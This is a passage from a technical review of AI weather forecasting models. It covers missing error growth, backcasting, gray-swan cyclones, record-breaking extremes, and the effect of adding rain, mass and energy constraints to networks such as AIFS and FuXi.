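The missing error growth is a bigger problem for research into how far ahead the weather can be predicted. Vonich and Hakim, who adjusted GraphCast's starting state for the 2021 heatwave, have since used machine learning to argue that the atmosphere is predictable beyond 30 days. If a learned model lacks the process that limits predictability, such a result may reflect the model and tell us little about the atmosphere. Selz and Craig trust conventional models more on this question.

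### Predicting the past

In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (August 2026), Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues propose a broader explanation. A network learns from pairs of weather states, one earlier and one later, and its design allows either to be the input. The researchers therefore began by training a second network on the same pairs in reverse, so that it predicted yesterday's weather from today's, which they call backcasting.

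An equation solver can't do this for long, because friction and mixing destroy detail. The simplest example is heat spreading along a bar. If one splits the temperature into waves, a wave with wavenumber k shrinks according to

T(k,t) = T(k,0)·exp(−κk²t)

where κ measures how fast heat spreads. Suppose that one wave shrinks to a thousandth of its size in a day. A wave half as long has four times the exponent, so it shrinks to a trillionth. Running the equation backwards turns the shrinking into growth. An error of one part in a trillion in the shorter wave then becomes as large as the wave itself in a day, and still shorter waves are far worse.

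The backcasting network did much better than this argument suggests. It was based on Pangu-Weather, with a 1° grid and 24-hour steps, and trained on 40 years of ERA5. Its anomaly correlation for 500 hPa height stayed above 0.6 for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for the forecasting network. The team repeated the experiment on PlaSim, a simplified climate model, with three types of network. Backcasting worked there too, although the gap between forecasting and backcasting skill was larger. PlaSim receives no observations, so the observational corrections in ERA5 cannot explain the result.

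Hassanzadeh and colleagues say that this only appears to break the second law of thermodynamics. The network estimates which earlier state, among states like those in the archive, best fits the present one, rather than running the equations backwards. Friction and mixing are also strongest at small scales that the archive leaves out, so the weather that remains is closer to reversible, though not fully. The past is hardest to predict in the tropics, where storms release the most heat. Forecasts of the west–east wind at 250 hPa lasted 1.9 times as long as backcasts there, and about 1.4 times as long further north and south.

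A network that had learned the large-scale dynamics correctly should be able to backcast, or predict earlier weather from later weather, to some extent. The barotropic vorticity equation, used for the first computer forecasts, can run in either direction if friction is left out. Backcasting therefore doesn't show that a network has learned the weather only as a sequence of pictures, even though a video can also be played backwards. Hassanzadeh and colleagues don't draw that conclusion either, and they cite Hakim and Masanam's disturbance experiments, among others, as evidence of learned dynamics. Backcasting skill is a good indicator of how much irreversible physics is in a model's data, but a poor indicator of whether the model has learned physics.

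### Putting the small scales back

The team attributes all of this to coarse-graining, meaning the removal of small scales, fast changes or some variables from the training data. Nobody has a complete record of the atmosphere, so they tested the idea on a toy system they could record completely.

They used a two-level version of the Lorenz system from Dueben and Bauer's experiment. The eight large-scale variables X obey the same equation as before. Each X is coupled to 32 small, fast variables, which obey

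dY_j/dt = −100·Y_{j+1}(Y_{j+2} − Y_{j−1}) − 10·Y_j + X

The Y variables change and lose energy about ten times faster than the X variables. One step of the equation solver corresponds to 36 minutes of weather by the usual conversion.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained 12 networks with the same design and squared-error loss, half to forecast and half to backcast. Some received only X and others both X and Y, with time steps of 36 minutes, 3 hours or 6 hours. X alone with 6-hour steps is the most like real weather data.

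The forecasting network trained on those coarse data behaved like the AI weather models. It predicted X well and had no butterfly effect, and its backcasting counterpart worked. When networks were trained on complete data, with both X and Y at every solver step, tiny errors grew fast, the smallest grew fastest, and backcasts blew up as they do in the solver. But the forecast error for X after 4.5 days was about seven times larger than that of the network trained on coarse data.

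The growth rates help explain the result. Tiny errors in X double in about 4 hours in the true system, because the Y variables feed them. They double in about 3 hours in the network trained on complete data and in about 30 hours in the one trained on coarse data. The coarse network learned the average effect of Y on X but not how errors in Y get into X.

This is strong evidence on error growth, since only the data differed between the networks. It is also evidence that the loss function isn't to blame, because networks trained on squared error showed butterfly-like growth when their data were complete.

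The sevenfold loss of accuracy is less convincing. With 36-minute steps, the network that received X and Y had a single-step error in X of 0.038, compared with 0.0056 for the network that received only X. More information should never make the best possible prediction worse, because a network can always ignore the extra inputs. The likely cause is the training, since the network had to predict all 264 variables and the eight X variables made up only 3% of its loss. Some of the forecast error may therefore come from giving X too little weight in training, with fast error growth then amplifying it. Retraining the network with more weight on X would separate the two causes.

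### Pangu-Weather with shorter steps

Pangu-Weather allows a partial test on real weather because its four networks take time steps of different lengths. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each network separately instead of combining them, starting from one date per month in 2020 and 2021.

Forecasts were skilful for 9.3 days with 24-hour steps but only 2.0 days with 1-hour steps. With 24-hour steps, small errors grew slowly, at a rate that did not depend on their size. With 1-hour steps, they grew quickly, and faster the smaller they were, starting at short wavelengths and spreading to longer ones. This error growth was fairly close to ICON's. The team turned off low-precision arithmetic and checked that identical starting states gave identical forecasts, so the growth wasn't the numerical noise that Selz and Craig had found.

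The team does not claim to have found the real butterfly effect, and the results give good reasons for caution. The fastest growth in the 1-hour network did not reliably occur where it was raining. At the smallest scales, the differences grew larger than is possible between two unrelated weather maps. Forecasts could become unphysical near the poles, and the team excluded latitudes above 60° from the main comparison.

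Another, more ordinary explanation for the loss of skill is that errors build up with every step. A nine-day forecast takes nine 24-hour steps but 216 one-hour steps, and Huawei trained none of the four networks on rollouts. GraphCast, which was trained on rollouts, takes six-hour steps and still forecasts as well as Pangu-Weather or better. If training the 1-hour network on rollouts restored its skill and preserved the butterfly-like error growth, that would show that accuracy and realistic error growth are compatible.

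### How leaving things out could help

It is still plausible that a network trained on coarse data gets much of the benefit of a fine grid without the rapid error growth. A finer grid helps an NWP model because the model can directly calculate processes it would otherwise approximate with rough formulas. But it also adds small, fast motions, through which errors spread to larger scales. The network learns the average effect of the small scales without having to represent them.

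Hassanzadeh and colleagues use this to help explain why old estimates of the data needed for forecasting were so wrong. The figure of 10³⁰ years comes from a 1994 paper by Huug van den Dool on analogue forecasting. In this method, a forecaster searches the archive for a past day whose weather map closely matches today's, then assumes the weather will develop as it did then.

The wait is so long because a match must agree on many features at once. Suppose a match means agreement to within a tenth of the normal range on each of d independent features. About one map in 10^d will then match. At one map a day, 10³⁰ years is long enough to find a match on about 33 features, which isn't many for the weather of a hemisphere. But if five features describe the weather around one place, one case in 100,000 will match, and a single ERA5 map has about a million grid points.

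Coarse-graining is one of several reasons that Hassanzadeh and colleagues give. Analogue forecasting relies on the nearest past cases, while a network fits a smooth function through all of them and can interpolate between them. Networks also learn from similar weather in other regions. The estimates also rested on uncertain assumptions about how many independent features the atmosphere has. The experiments don't show how much each reason contributed, because the team never varied the amount of training data. Local learning probably contributed a great deal since, as Selz and Craig point out, Lorenz was looking for matches over a whole hemisphere.

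The two teams disagree about what is wrong with the training data. Selz and Craig point to errors in the analyses, which are far larger than the perturbations they tested, while Hassanzadeh and colleagues point to missing scales and variables. The results from PlaSim and the Lorenz system support the second explanation, because their data contain no analysis errors and networks trained on coarse versions still lacked the butterfly effect. Both explanations could hold for ERA5, and a more detailed reanalysis would not remove the analysis errors.

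### Energy moving between scales

How energy moves between scales is a separate test of a model's physics. The Earth's rotation and the layering of the air keep large-scale winds nearly horizontal, and in such a flow energy tends to pass from small eddies to larger ones.

Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues looked for this upscale transfer in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (September 2026). They compared four probabilistic models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, using 50 forecasts from each over five days. For each wavelength they calculated how the energy of the wind at 500 hPa had changed since the start:

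ΔKE(k,t) = KE(k,t) − KE(k,0)

All four models closely matched ECMWF's ensemble at wavelengths longer than about 800 km. They differed at shorter wavelengths, in the range called the mesoscale.

| Model | Type | Amount of mesoscale energy | Change in small-scale energy after 4.5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF ensemble | Equation solver | Reference | Falls |
| NeuralGCM | Hybrid | Too low below about 570 km | Falls, but too little at the smallest scales |
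| FourCastNet 3 | Purely data-driven | Realistic | Near zero, with an artificial peak around 400 km |
| GenCast | Purely data-driven | Realistic | Rises |
| AIFS ensemble | Data-driven | Realistic | Rises |

The purely data-driven models thus had realistic amounts of energy but did not seem to move it realistically. NeuralGCM had too little energy but seemed to move it more realistically, which Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues credit to its equation solver. They suspect that its lack of energy comes partly from its training, since its developers left short waves out of one part of the loss. For GenCast and the AIFS ensemble, they suspect that the unrealistic movement comes from the random noise that makes the forecasts differ. This noise is unrelated from one point to the next, whereas FourCastNet 3 and NeuralGCM use noise with smoother patterns.

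However, a change in energy is not the same as a transfer of energy. At any scale,

change = transfer from other scales + sources − dissipation

and ΔKE gives only the total. The filters in NeuralGCM's solver remove short waves, so the model's small-scale energy could fall without any of it moving to larger scales. To settle this, one would have to calculate the transfer term itself from the winds. Part of GenCast's rise could also be an adjustment, since the forecasts started from ERA5, which contains less small-scale energy than the operational analyses on which Google fine-tuned some versions of the model.

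All the forecasts began on 26 June 2021, the stormy day that Selz and Craig had used. The evidence for GenCast is better because Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A spectral test of the butterfly effect and physical consistency*, studied its forecasts throughout 2021 and also found too much energy at the smallest scales. According to *Good Forecast, Missing Physics*, an account of that study, energy at wavelengths below 400 km drifted upwards instead of draining away. The rotating and diverging parts of the wind also became equally strong at those wavelengths, as one would expect of random noise. The same pattern appeared in four versions of GenCast and in the AIFS ensemble. The results for NeuralGCM and FourCastNet 3 still come only from forecasts that began on 26 June.

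The study by Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues provides less evidence about the butterfly effect than its title suggests. They did not add tiny perturbations, and in three of the four models the differences at a wavelength of 400 km were already near their maximum at the first output time, leaving no room for rapid growth. Only NeuralGCM started with much smaller differences, and these did not grow as they should have. At wavelengths of 4,000 km and more, the spread in all four models developed realistically.

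### Better constraints or better data?

The two 2026 studies reach opposite conclusions. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues say that AI models need better physical constraints to predict weather patterns and extremes reliably. Hassanzadeh and colleagues describe the information in the training data as something "that no architecture or loss function can substitute for". They note that NeuralGCM, a hybrid model, also lacks the butterfly effect.

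Part of the disagreement comes from treating two phenomena as one. The winds involved in moving energy between weather systems of 400 and 1,000 km are in the archive, so a constraint could plausibly correct how a model represents that transfer. The butterfly effect begins in storms that are mostly missing from the archive, and requiring total energy to stay constant does not determine how errors grow inside a storm.

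Physical knowledge can supply some of what coarse data lack, so the strong claim about data goes too far if it covers every kind of physics. ICON on an 80 km grid contains no individual storms either, yet its equations and storm formulas produced fast error growth. Judging by NeuralGCM, solving the large-scale equations isn't enough, at least when the network that handles storms is trained on average forecast error. Hassanzadeh and colleagues themselves suggest that memory of earlier states and random forcing could replace some of the missing information. Theory supports this, because removing the fast variables from a system of equations leaves terms of these two kinds.

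A first experiment could reuse the Lorenz system, which takes little computing power. A network would get only the X data but have the known equation for X built in, so that it had to learn only the effect of Y. Hassanzadeh and colleagues did not test this, because they varied the data and kept the design fixed. If the network reproduced the fast error growth, physical structure would have made up for the missing data; otherwise, their claim would be much stronger. A third version with random forcing would show whether their suggestion works.

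The decisive experiment would start with a long global simulation on a grid fine enough for storms. Researchers would train two networks on the full-detail data and two on a coarse-grained version, adding physical constraints to one network in each pair. They would match the networks' single-step errors and start forecasts on many dates. The simulation could be rerun with tiny changes, which is impossible with the real atmosphere, so its true error growth and energy transfer would be known. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues would be right if constraints corrected these two properties in the coarse-trained networks, while Hassanzadeh and colleagues would be right if only training on full detail produced them correctly.

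Selz and Craig doubt that training on such a simulation is feasible, because the simulation would have to be very long and the network very large. The network would also learn any faults in the simulation. They suggest a more modest method: training a probabilistic model on ensembles that an NWP model produced from tiny perturbations. But such a model would work only for perturbations of the size in its training data.

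Forecasters might not want the butterfly effect in AI models even if it could be restored. Many NWP models leave out sound waves, which take a lot of computation and barely affect the weather. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ask whether the butterfly effect could be left out in the same way, but note that small scales matter far more to the weather than sound does. The spread of an ensemble forecast for several weeks ahead is reliable only if errors grow at the right rate. Climate models trained on daily averages may miss even more physics. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also ask whether the same gap in the data partly explains why AI models have trouble with weather more extreme than any they trained on.

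## Forecasting weather that has no precedent in the data

The small scales missing from the archive may be part of the reason AI models have trouble with extreme weather. A simpler reason is that the archive contains few examples of extreme weather, and none of the events that will set the next records.

Unprecedented weather is a good test of whether a network has learned physical laws. Pressure differences push on the air according to the same formula in a record storm as in a weak one, so an NWP model can in principle produce a storm deeper than any in the archive. (Its parameterisations are less reliable in such a storm, because scientists fitted many of them to past observations.) A network that had learned the same relationships should also be able to produce one, whereas a network that had learned only the usual patterns would have no basis for doing so.

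These are also the events for which people most need warnings. In the 2021 heatwave in the north-western United States and Canada, temperatures beat local records by up to 5°C. The climate scientist Erich Fischer says accurate forecasts are "most needed" before potentially record-breaking weather because they trigger the warning systems that limit the damage (Tandon, 2026, *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*).

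### Hiding the strongest cyclones from a network

Meteorologists call an event a gray swan if it is physically possible but absent from the historical record. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) created artificial gray swans by removing strong storms from the training data. They trained the original FourCastNet, an early data-driven model with 20 variables and six-hour steps, from scratch on several versions of ERA5 for 1979 to 2015.

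The team removed from one version of the training data every weather map with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics. This removed roughly all Category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones, along with a quarter of the data. For a control version, they removed a quarter of the maps at random but kept all the strong cyclones. They trained five networks on each version and tested them on 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa in ERA5, roughly Category 5. Each network forecast each storm from 51 slightly different starting states, giving 5,100 forecasts for each version.

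The networks that had trained on strong cyclones forecast the Category 5 storms fairly well, though somewhat too weak. The others failed to forecast their intensity. When started a day before a storm reached 988 hPa, they forecast that it would deepen for about a day and then almost stop, with its pressure barely falling below 980 hPa. When started a day after it had passed 988 hPa, they forecast that it would weaken. Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 140 km/h in 24 hours in 2023, but every forecast from these networks kept its pressure above 980 hPa for five days. A forecaster relying on them would have expected a Category 3 storm and would have had no sign that the forecast was wrong.

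The usual scores did not reveal the problem. Networks trained with and without strong cyclones had similar RMSE and anomaly correlation for global and tropical weather. They also predicted storm tracks and weaker cyclones about equally well.

The training data of the networks that failed still included pressures below 988 hPa, from many deep mid-latitude storms. But what the networks learned from those storms did not carry over to tropical cyclones. Mid-latitude storms draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones draw theirs from the heat released when water vapour condenses and have their strongest winds close to the centre.

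What the networks learned about strong cyclones did carry over between oceans. Sun and colleagues also trained networks on data with strong cyclones removed from only the western Pacific or only the North Atlantic. These networks forecast intensification for every Category 5 storm tested in the basin with the removed cyclones, often to well below 970 hPa. They were generally less accurate than networks trained on all the data, although the difference was small for 3 of the 13 Pacific storms. The networks mostly learned something more general about cyclones, even though they could have learned from the location information implicit in weather maps that strong cyclones never occur in one of the oceans.

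This is strong evidence because only the training data differed, but it comes from one early model. Sun and colleagues expect newer models to have the same failure because they learn in much the same way, but retraining those models would have taken far more computing power.

The team also checked gradient-wind balance, the relationship between wind and pressure that GraphCast mostly kept in its artificially strengthened hurricanes. In FourCastNet's forecasts, this balance broke down within about 200 km of the storm's centre. It broke down about as badly in the networks that predicted Category 5 storms as in those that didn't, so a lack of balance can't be the main reason for the failure to predict them. Enforcing the balance might not help, because a cyclone can be perfectly balanced and still much too weak.

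### Dubai's record rain

On 16 April 2024, the area around Dubai had about 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, averaged over a 100 km square in ERA5. The highest value in the training data was 33 mm. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) found in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* that GraphCast and AIFS both predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead, and that GraphCast predicted over 40 mm eight days ahead. ECMWF's equation solver also forecast the storm well.

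FuXi's five-day forecast stayed below the old record, but its one-day forecast reached 44 mm. Its developers had optimised it for long forecasts using a method that smooths out small-scale detail, and this smoothing probably explains more of its error than the lack of a precedent in its training data.

A network could predict such an event by extrapolating from weaker storms around Dubai, or by applying what it had learned from equally strong storms elsewhere, which Sun and colleagues call translocation. The Dubai storm was a common type of mid-latitude cyclone in an unusual place. The local wind and humidity were each within their past range, but together they carried an unprecedented amount of moisture north. The training data contained many similar storms between 20°N and 50°N with as much rain or more, up to 126 mm in 12 hours.

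To find out which explanation was right, the team fine-tuned GraphCast on altered data. They capped the rain from similar storms outside the Dubai area at 30 mm in 12 hours and left Dubai's own data unchanged. The fine-tuned network still predicted the right circulation, and its global accuracy hardly changed, but its forecast of Dubai's rain dropped to just over 30 mm. GraphCast had therefore relied on storms elsewhere to forecast the rain in Dubai. Dueben and Bauer had expected this benefit from sharing weights across the globe.

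The test is less convincing as evidence that GraphCast cannot extrapolate. Removing strong cyclones left a gap in FourCastNet's training data, whereas capping the rain gave GraphCast false examples, in which very moist air produced only 30 mm. Fine-tuning on those examples would have damaged a correct general rule for rain if GraphCast had learned one. A cleaner test would retrain the network from scratch without the wettest storms, which Sun and colleagues considered too expensive.

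Sun and colleagues also looked at five storms from 2020 to 2023 that each brought more than 90 mm of rain in 12 hours somewhere between 20°N and 50°N. Five days ahead, GraphCast predicted only 30 to 60 mm. But the training data contained similar storms with heavier rain than these five, so the forecasts did not require extrapolation. They attribute the errors partly to the rarity of such storms and partly to blur.

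### Thousands of broken records

Weather often breaks local records. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) identifies the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest winds in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, for each month and each grid cell on land outside Antarctica. In 2020 the weather broke these records 162,751 times for heat, 32,991 times for cold and 53,345 times for wind. Many of these cases come from neighbouring cells in the same event.

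The team compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast from its equation solver. Across all weather, the AI models mostly had lower errors. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had lower errors at nearly all forecast lengths, and its advantage was largest in short forecasts. The AI models predicted too few records, and the temperatures they forecast were too low for heat records and too high for cold records.

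The AI models' errors two days ahead grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record fell, as if their forecasts were loosely capped near the old record. Most of this error was bias. HRES's error was nearly constant for cold records, and it tended to underestimate heat and wind only slightly. Results were similar for 2018 and for versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather that started from ECMWF's operational analyses. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the AI models interpolate between past weather patterns, while physical principles let HRES go beyond them.

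Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*. They argue that networks trained to minimize average error should not be compared with HRES on extremes, because only the networks are optimized to predict the mean of the possible outcomes.

Suppose the temperatures still possible in a town average 38°C with a standard deviation of 2°C, and the record is 40°C. If the distribution is a bell curve, the temperature breaks the record about one time in six, and it then averages 41°C. A model that perfectly forecasts the mean predicts 38°C, so it never predicts a record and is on average 3°C too low when one occurs. If the temperature reaches 43°C, the forecast is 5°C too low. So an error that grows with the margin by which the temperature beats the record doesn't have to come from a failure to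 extrapolate.

But this can't fully explain why HRES did better. A single run drawn at random from the same possible outcomes would also average 38°C on the record days, because its random departures from the mean are unrelated to the real ones. Its extra scatter would increase the RMSE on those days from 3.2 to 3.8°C. The gap was also largest in short forecasts, where the possible outcomes differ least and averaging should matter least. HRES must have had some other advantage, possibly its physics, a better starting state, or being checked against analyses from ECMWF's own system.

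Testing models only on cases where a record was broken can also favour a model that predicts extremes too often. Zhang and colleagues addressed this by comparing HRES with the operational version of GraphCast in cases where both had forecast a record. HRES still had the lower error, although there were far fewer such cases.

Wessel and colleagues found a similar gap within ECMWF's system. For heat records in 2022, HRES forecast higher temperatures than the ensemble mean in more than 80% of cases and had a much lower error. The equation solver produced both forecasts, so a gap like this does not by itself prove that a network failed to extrapolate.

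### Comparing ensembles instead

To avoid the problem, Wessel and colleagues compared ensembles with ensembles. They tested two Google models, the operational version of GenCast and WeatherNext 2, on temperatures near the ground over land in 2022. One of their measures was the Brier score,

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability of a record and o is 1 if the record falls and 0 if it doesn't. They also applied a standard statistical correction to ECMWF's ensemble, fitted to its forecasts from 2018 and 2019. In the table, the Brier scores and the ratios are for forecasts three days ahead, and the missed records cover forecasts from 12 hours to five days.

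| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for heat records | Records hotter than every member | Records observed per record forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF | Reference | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| ECMWF, corrected | 14% | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| GenCast | 21% | 11–21% | About 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% | 0.97 |

Both AI ensembles beat ECMWF's and predicted about the right number of records. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature exceeded every member of ECMWF's ensemble, even in the forecast made 12 hours ahead, while the AI models gave a substantial probability to values near the real one. The simple correction removed most of ECMWF's misses but then predicted too many records. Part of the AI models' advantage therefore probably comes from better calibration near the ground rather than better simulation of how heatwaves develop.

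The result also depends on which dataset defines the records. ECMWF's operational analyses contained 795,818 heat records in 2022 and ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 appeared in both. When Wessel and colleagues used ERA5 as the reference, the AI models lost much of their lead, and ECMWF's ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. When measured against 5,778 weather stations, the AI models were ahead again, by 7–10% three days ahead and 16–19% half a day later. The station results deserve more weight, because neither AI model trained directly on station measurements.

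This counters the broad claim that AI models can't forecast record heat, but it provides little evidence about cold or wind. Wessel and colleagues do not rule out problems with extrapolation. In June, before the Wessel study came out, Dumé (2026) reported in *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events* that Zhang's team was also testing probabilistic models and suspected they had similar limits.

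Local heat records may also be an easier test than they seem. A temperature that breaks the record in London is ordinary in southern Spain, so a network may be able to apply what it learned from Spanish data to London. The test of FourCastNet was harder because the model's training data had no comparable tropical cyclone anywhere.

### Weak winds and invented storms

Newer models still make tropical cyclones too weak, but not necessarily because strong ones are rare. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* compared forecasts of 41 cyclones from 2025 and found that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted the location better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of them. However, FGN's peak winds were too low in short and medium-range forecasts. ERA5 also underestimates cyclone winds, and FGN's winds stayed close to ERA5's even though its developers fine-tuned it on ECMWF's operational analyses.

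Training on better examples of cyclones seems to improve forecasts. Google trained WeatherNext Cyclones on a worldwide database of past cyclones as well as on analyses. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that its forecasts of track, intensity and size for 2023 to 2025 gave an extra day or more of lead time compared with leading operational models. This suggests much of the earlier weakness came from the training data. We can't infer from this result how the model would handle a cyclone stronger than any in the database.

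Researchers can also search for unprecedented storms directly. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, used gradients from a differentiable weather model to find small changes to the starting state of Hurricane Fiona (2022). The altered storm followed a path like Hurricane Sandy's in 2012, with a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. They found similar storms by altering four other Atlantic hurricanes. The model can therefore produce events outside the historical record, but no observations show whether the real atmosphere would do the same. Running the altered starting states in an independent NWP model would be a useful check.

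### Warmer climates

Climate change shifts the whole range of temperature and humidity, so even ordinary days can fall outside the training data. AI models still seem to make fairly good short forecasts in these conditions. Rackow and colleagues (2024) started AI forecasts from cooler and warmer climates, and Sun and colleagues describe the models' short-term skill in that study as relatively robust. This is a mild test, though, because the starting state already contains the warming and the network only has to carry it forward for a few days.

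The AIMIP project tests AI models in long simulations by giving them the observed sea surface temperatures from 1979 to 2024 and comparing how their simulated atmospheres respond. According to *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate*, several models respond realistically to El Niño, but some show too little warming over the period. When the seas are made uniformly warmer than observed, the models' responses diverge. The historical record contains only one course of warming, so networks have little to learn from.

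Including an equation solver has not removed this problem. NeuralGCM's developers say their hybrid does not extrapolate to substantially different future climates. Its solver's equations still hold in a warmer climate, but its network learned the effects of clouds, rain and radiation from today's climate.

The best evidence that encoded physics can help in a new climate comes from work by Beucler and colleagues on climate-invariant inputs. Earlier networks for small-scale processes worked in climates 1–2°C warmer than their training data but made large errors at 4°C, even when they obeyed conservation laws exactly. Beucler and colleagues therefore changed the inputs, replacing the amount of water vapour with relative humidity. The most vapour that air near the ground can hold grows by roughly 7% per degree, so 8°C of warming raises it by about 70%, but relative humidity still lies mostly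 between 0 and 1. They also replaced temperature with a measure of buoyancy, or how strongly a plume of air from near the ground would rise through the air above it.

In two of the three atmospheric models, the networks were trained on a climate with surface temperatures 4°C below the present and tested on one 4°C above it. This 8°C gap is a much harder test than the ones that earlier networks had failed. The team chose the new inputs using only the cold and present-day climates of one model, so it did not tune them to the warm test cases. With these inputs, the networks remained accurate on stored data.

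Rewriting the inputs works for much the same reason as translocation. In both cases, the new weather resembles something in the training data, so the network doesn't have to extrapolate. Doing the same for a record cyclone would require inputs that stay within their usual range as the storm strengthens.

### Encoded physics or the full equations

None of these studies shows that encoded physics improves a global forecast of unprecedented weather. The climate-invariant inputs come closest, but they helped only in tests on stored data, with networks that replace one part of a climate model. The nearest evidence for forecasting is a test of NeuralGCM in the appendix to Wessel and colleagues' study. NeuralGCM predicted extreme heat about 1.5 km above the ground in 2020 better than ECMWF's ensemble at most thresholds, but its advantage for record-breaking heat was not statistically significant.

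The evidence for full NWP is stronger but mixed. HRES forecast record heat, cold and wind better than three older AI models did, but newer AI ensembles forecast record heat better than ECMWF's ensemble did. Solving the equations therefore no longer guarantees a better forecast of record heat. Nobody has made the same comparison between the latest AI ensembles and NWP for record cold and wind, and events stronger than any previous ones of their kind anywhere in the world are too rare for forecasts of them to be scored reliably.

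Retraining NeuralGCM without strong tropical cyclones would test encoded physics much more directly. If its storms still deepened as much as those in a version trained on all the data, the solver would have made up for the missing examples. The solver might not be able to, because a cyclone gets its energy from condensation, which NeuralGCM represents with its neural network rather than the solver. The model's coarse grid would also limit storm strength in both versions.

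Physical models can also supply the missing examples. Sun and colleagues suggest simulating rare, very strong storms with a physical model and adding them to a network's training data. A fast AI model could pick out the simulations most likely to produce such storms, so that the slower physical model runs only those. The network would then learn from events that have never happened, but it would also learn any errors in how the physical model simulates them.

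## What constraints change when they are added to a forecaster

Several teams have measured what a physical law adds to forecasts of ordinary weather by training the same network with and without the law and comparing the results. The clearest improvement so far came from the simplest rule, that rain can't be negative.

### Keeping rain above zero

It is hard to train a network to predict exactly zero with a squared-error loss. The version of AIFS that ECMWF ran before February 2025 often predicted slightly negative rain, and it also predicted drizzle across areas that stayed dry. ECMWF clipped the negative values to zero after each forecast, but this did not reduce the drizzle.

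For the operational version, Moldovan and colleagues put the clipping inside the network as a final layer:

rain = max(0, r)

Here r is the raw output. With this layer used during training, any negative r counts as a forecast of no rain, so the network no longer has to output exactly zero. A similar layer keeps cloud cover between 0 and 100%. The network now predicts convective rain, which falls from rising air in showers and storms, as a fraction of total rain. In the older version, convective rain often exceeded total rain, which is impossible.

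The new version also had more training data and extra variables, so the team retrained it without the limit on total rain to isolate the limit's effect. In forecasts for June to August 2023, the rain scores fell to about those of the older version. The limit therefore explains most of the improvement in rain forecasts, which was up to 12% at short range and equivalent to about a day of lead time. The team scored the forecasts against weather stations, so the gain is in skill as well as plausibility.

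When Moldovan and colleagues removed the final layer from the trained model, r was strongly negative over the Sahara and rose smoothly towards zero near areas of rain. The size of the negative number seems to reflect how unlikely rain is. A small change in a negative r doesn't alter the forecast, so training can't correct the network directly at those points. The limit doesn't help with heavy rain, and the model still predicts more than 10 mm a day too rarely. The team attributes this to blur and a coarser grid than that of ECMWF's equation solver.

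### Closing the budgets of air, water and energy

In *Improving AI weather prediction models using global mass and energy conservation schemes*, Sha, Schreck and colleagues (2025) imposed several laws at once. They trained two versions of FuXi on 1° ERA5 data, one without constraints and one with four corrections after its last layer. The corrections acted at every six-hour step in both training and forecasting.

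| Order | Rule | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rain and humidity can't be negative | Set negative values to zero |
| 2 | The total mass of dry air, M, stays at its starting value, M₀ | Adjust humidity q in the lower atmosphere until M = M₀ |
| 3 | Total water in the air, W, changes only by evaporation E and rain P | P* = P·(ΣE − ΔW/Δt)/ΣP |
| 4 | Total energy changes only by what enters or leaves the atmosphere | T* = γT + (γ − 1)·(L·q + Φ_s + ½\|V\|²)/c_p |

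The sums run over the globe, and γ is the ratio of the total energy the law requires to the total the network predicted. Each correction multiplies the relevant quantity by the same factor everywhere, so these are hard constraints on global totals, not on individual places.

The corrections closed the budgets almost completely. They cut the energy imbalance from roughly 20 watts per square metre to a few millionths of a watt, and the error in dry air by 80–95%. The remaining error comes from rounding in the computer's arithmetic. The corrections lengthened the first stage of training from about 50 to 60 minutes per pass through the data.

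Forecasts also became more accurate. From about day four, the constrained version had lower errors in pressure, temperature and the height of the 500 hPa surface, and its advantage grew with time. The two versions had the same energy spectrum, so the constrained one did not get its lower RMSE by blurring the forecasts more. This is good evidence of a real gain in skill. The study's headline gains of 5–10% for these and other variables are relative to ECMWF's model, though, and by day ten the unconstrained FuXi had most of that advantage too. Forecasts of the heat and radiation that enter or leave the atmosphere improved by only 0.3–0.5% compared with the unconstrained version.

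Rain forecasts improved most. In the first two days, the unconstrained version scored about 20% worse than ECMWF's model on a measure that sorts rain into dry, light and heavy. The constrained version scored slightly worse than ECMWF's model until day three and 5–7% better afterwards. Most of the difference between the two versions came from drizzle that the unconstrained one predicted in dry regions such as the Sahara.

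Correcting the global precipitation total can remove drizzle in particular places because the correction increases the training error caused by false drizzle, so the network learns to avoid predicting it. Suppose that, of two areas of equal size, one should get 10 mm of rain and the other none, and the network predicts 10 mm and 1 mm. If evaporation allows only 10 mm in total, the layer multiplies both values by 10/11, giving 9.1 and 0.9 mm. The summed squared error rises from 1 to about 1.65.

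Sha and colleagues credit the water budget for this improvement, but the constrained version also had the rule against negative rain. In AIFS, which had no budget constraint, that rule alone accounted for most of the gain in rain forecasts. Testing a third version of FuXi with only that rule would show how much the budget adds.

The rule for dry air is also flawed, because it holds total water constant when the real total rises and falls with the seasons. This version of FuXi uses fixed pressure levels from 1000 to 1 hPa, so the total mass of air between them never changes, and if the dry part is constant, the water must be too. This matters little over ten days, but in a run of several months the correction would keep total water at its first-day value. The tests lasted no longer than 15 days, so they don't show how the corrections would affect long runs.

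### Heavy rain needed a different change

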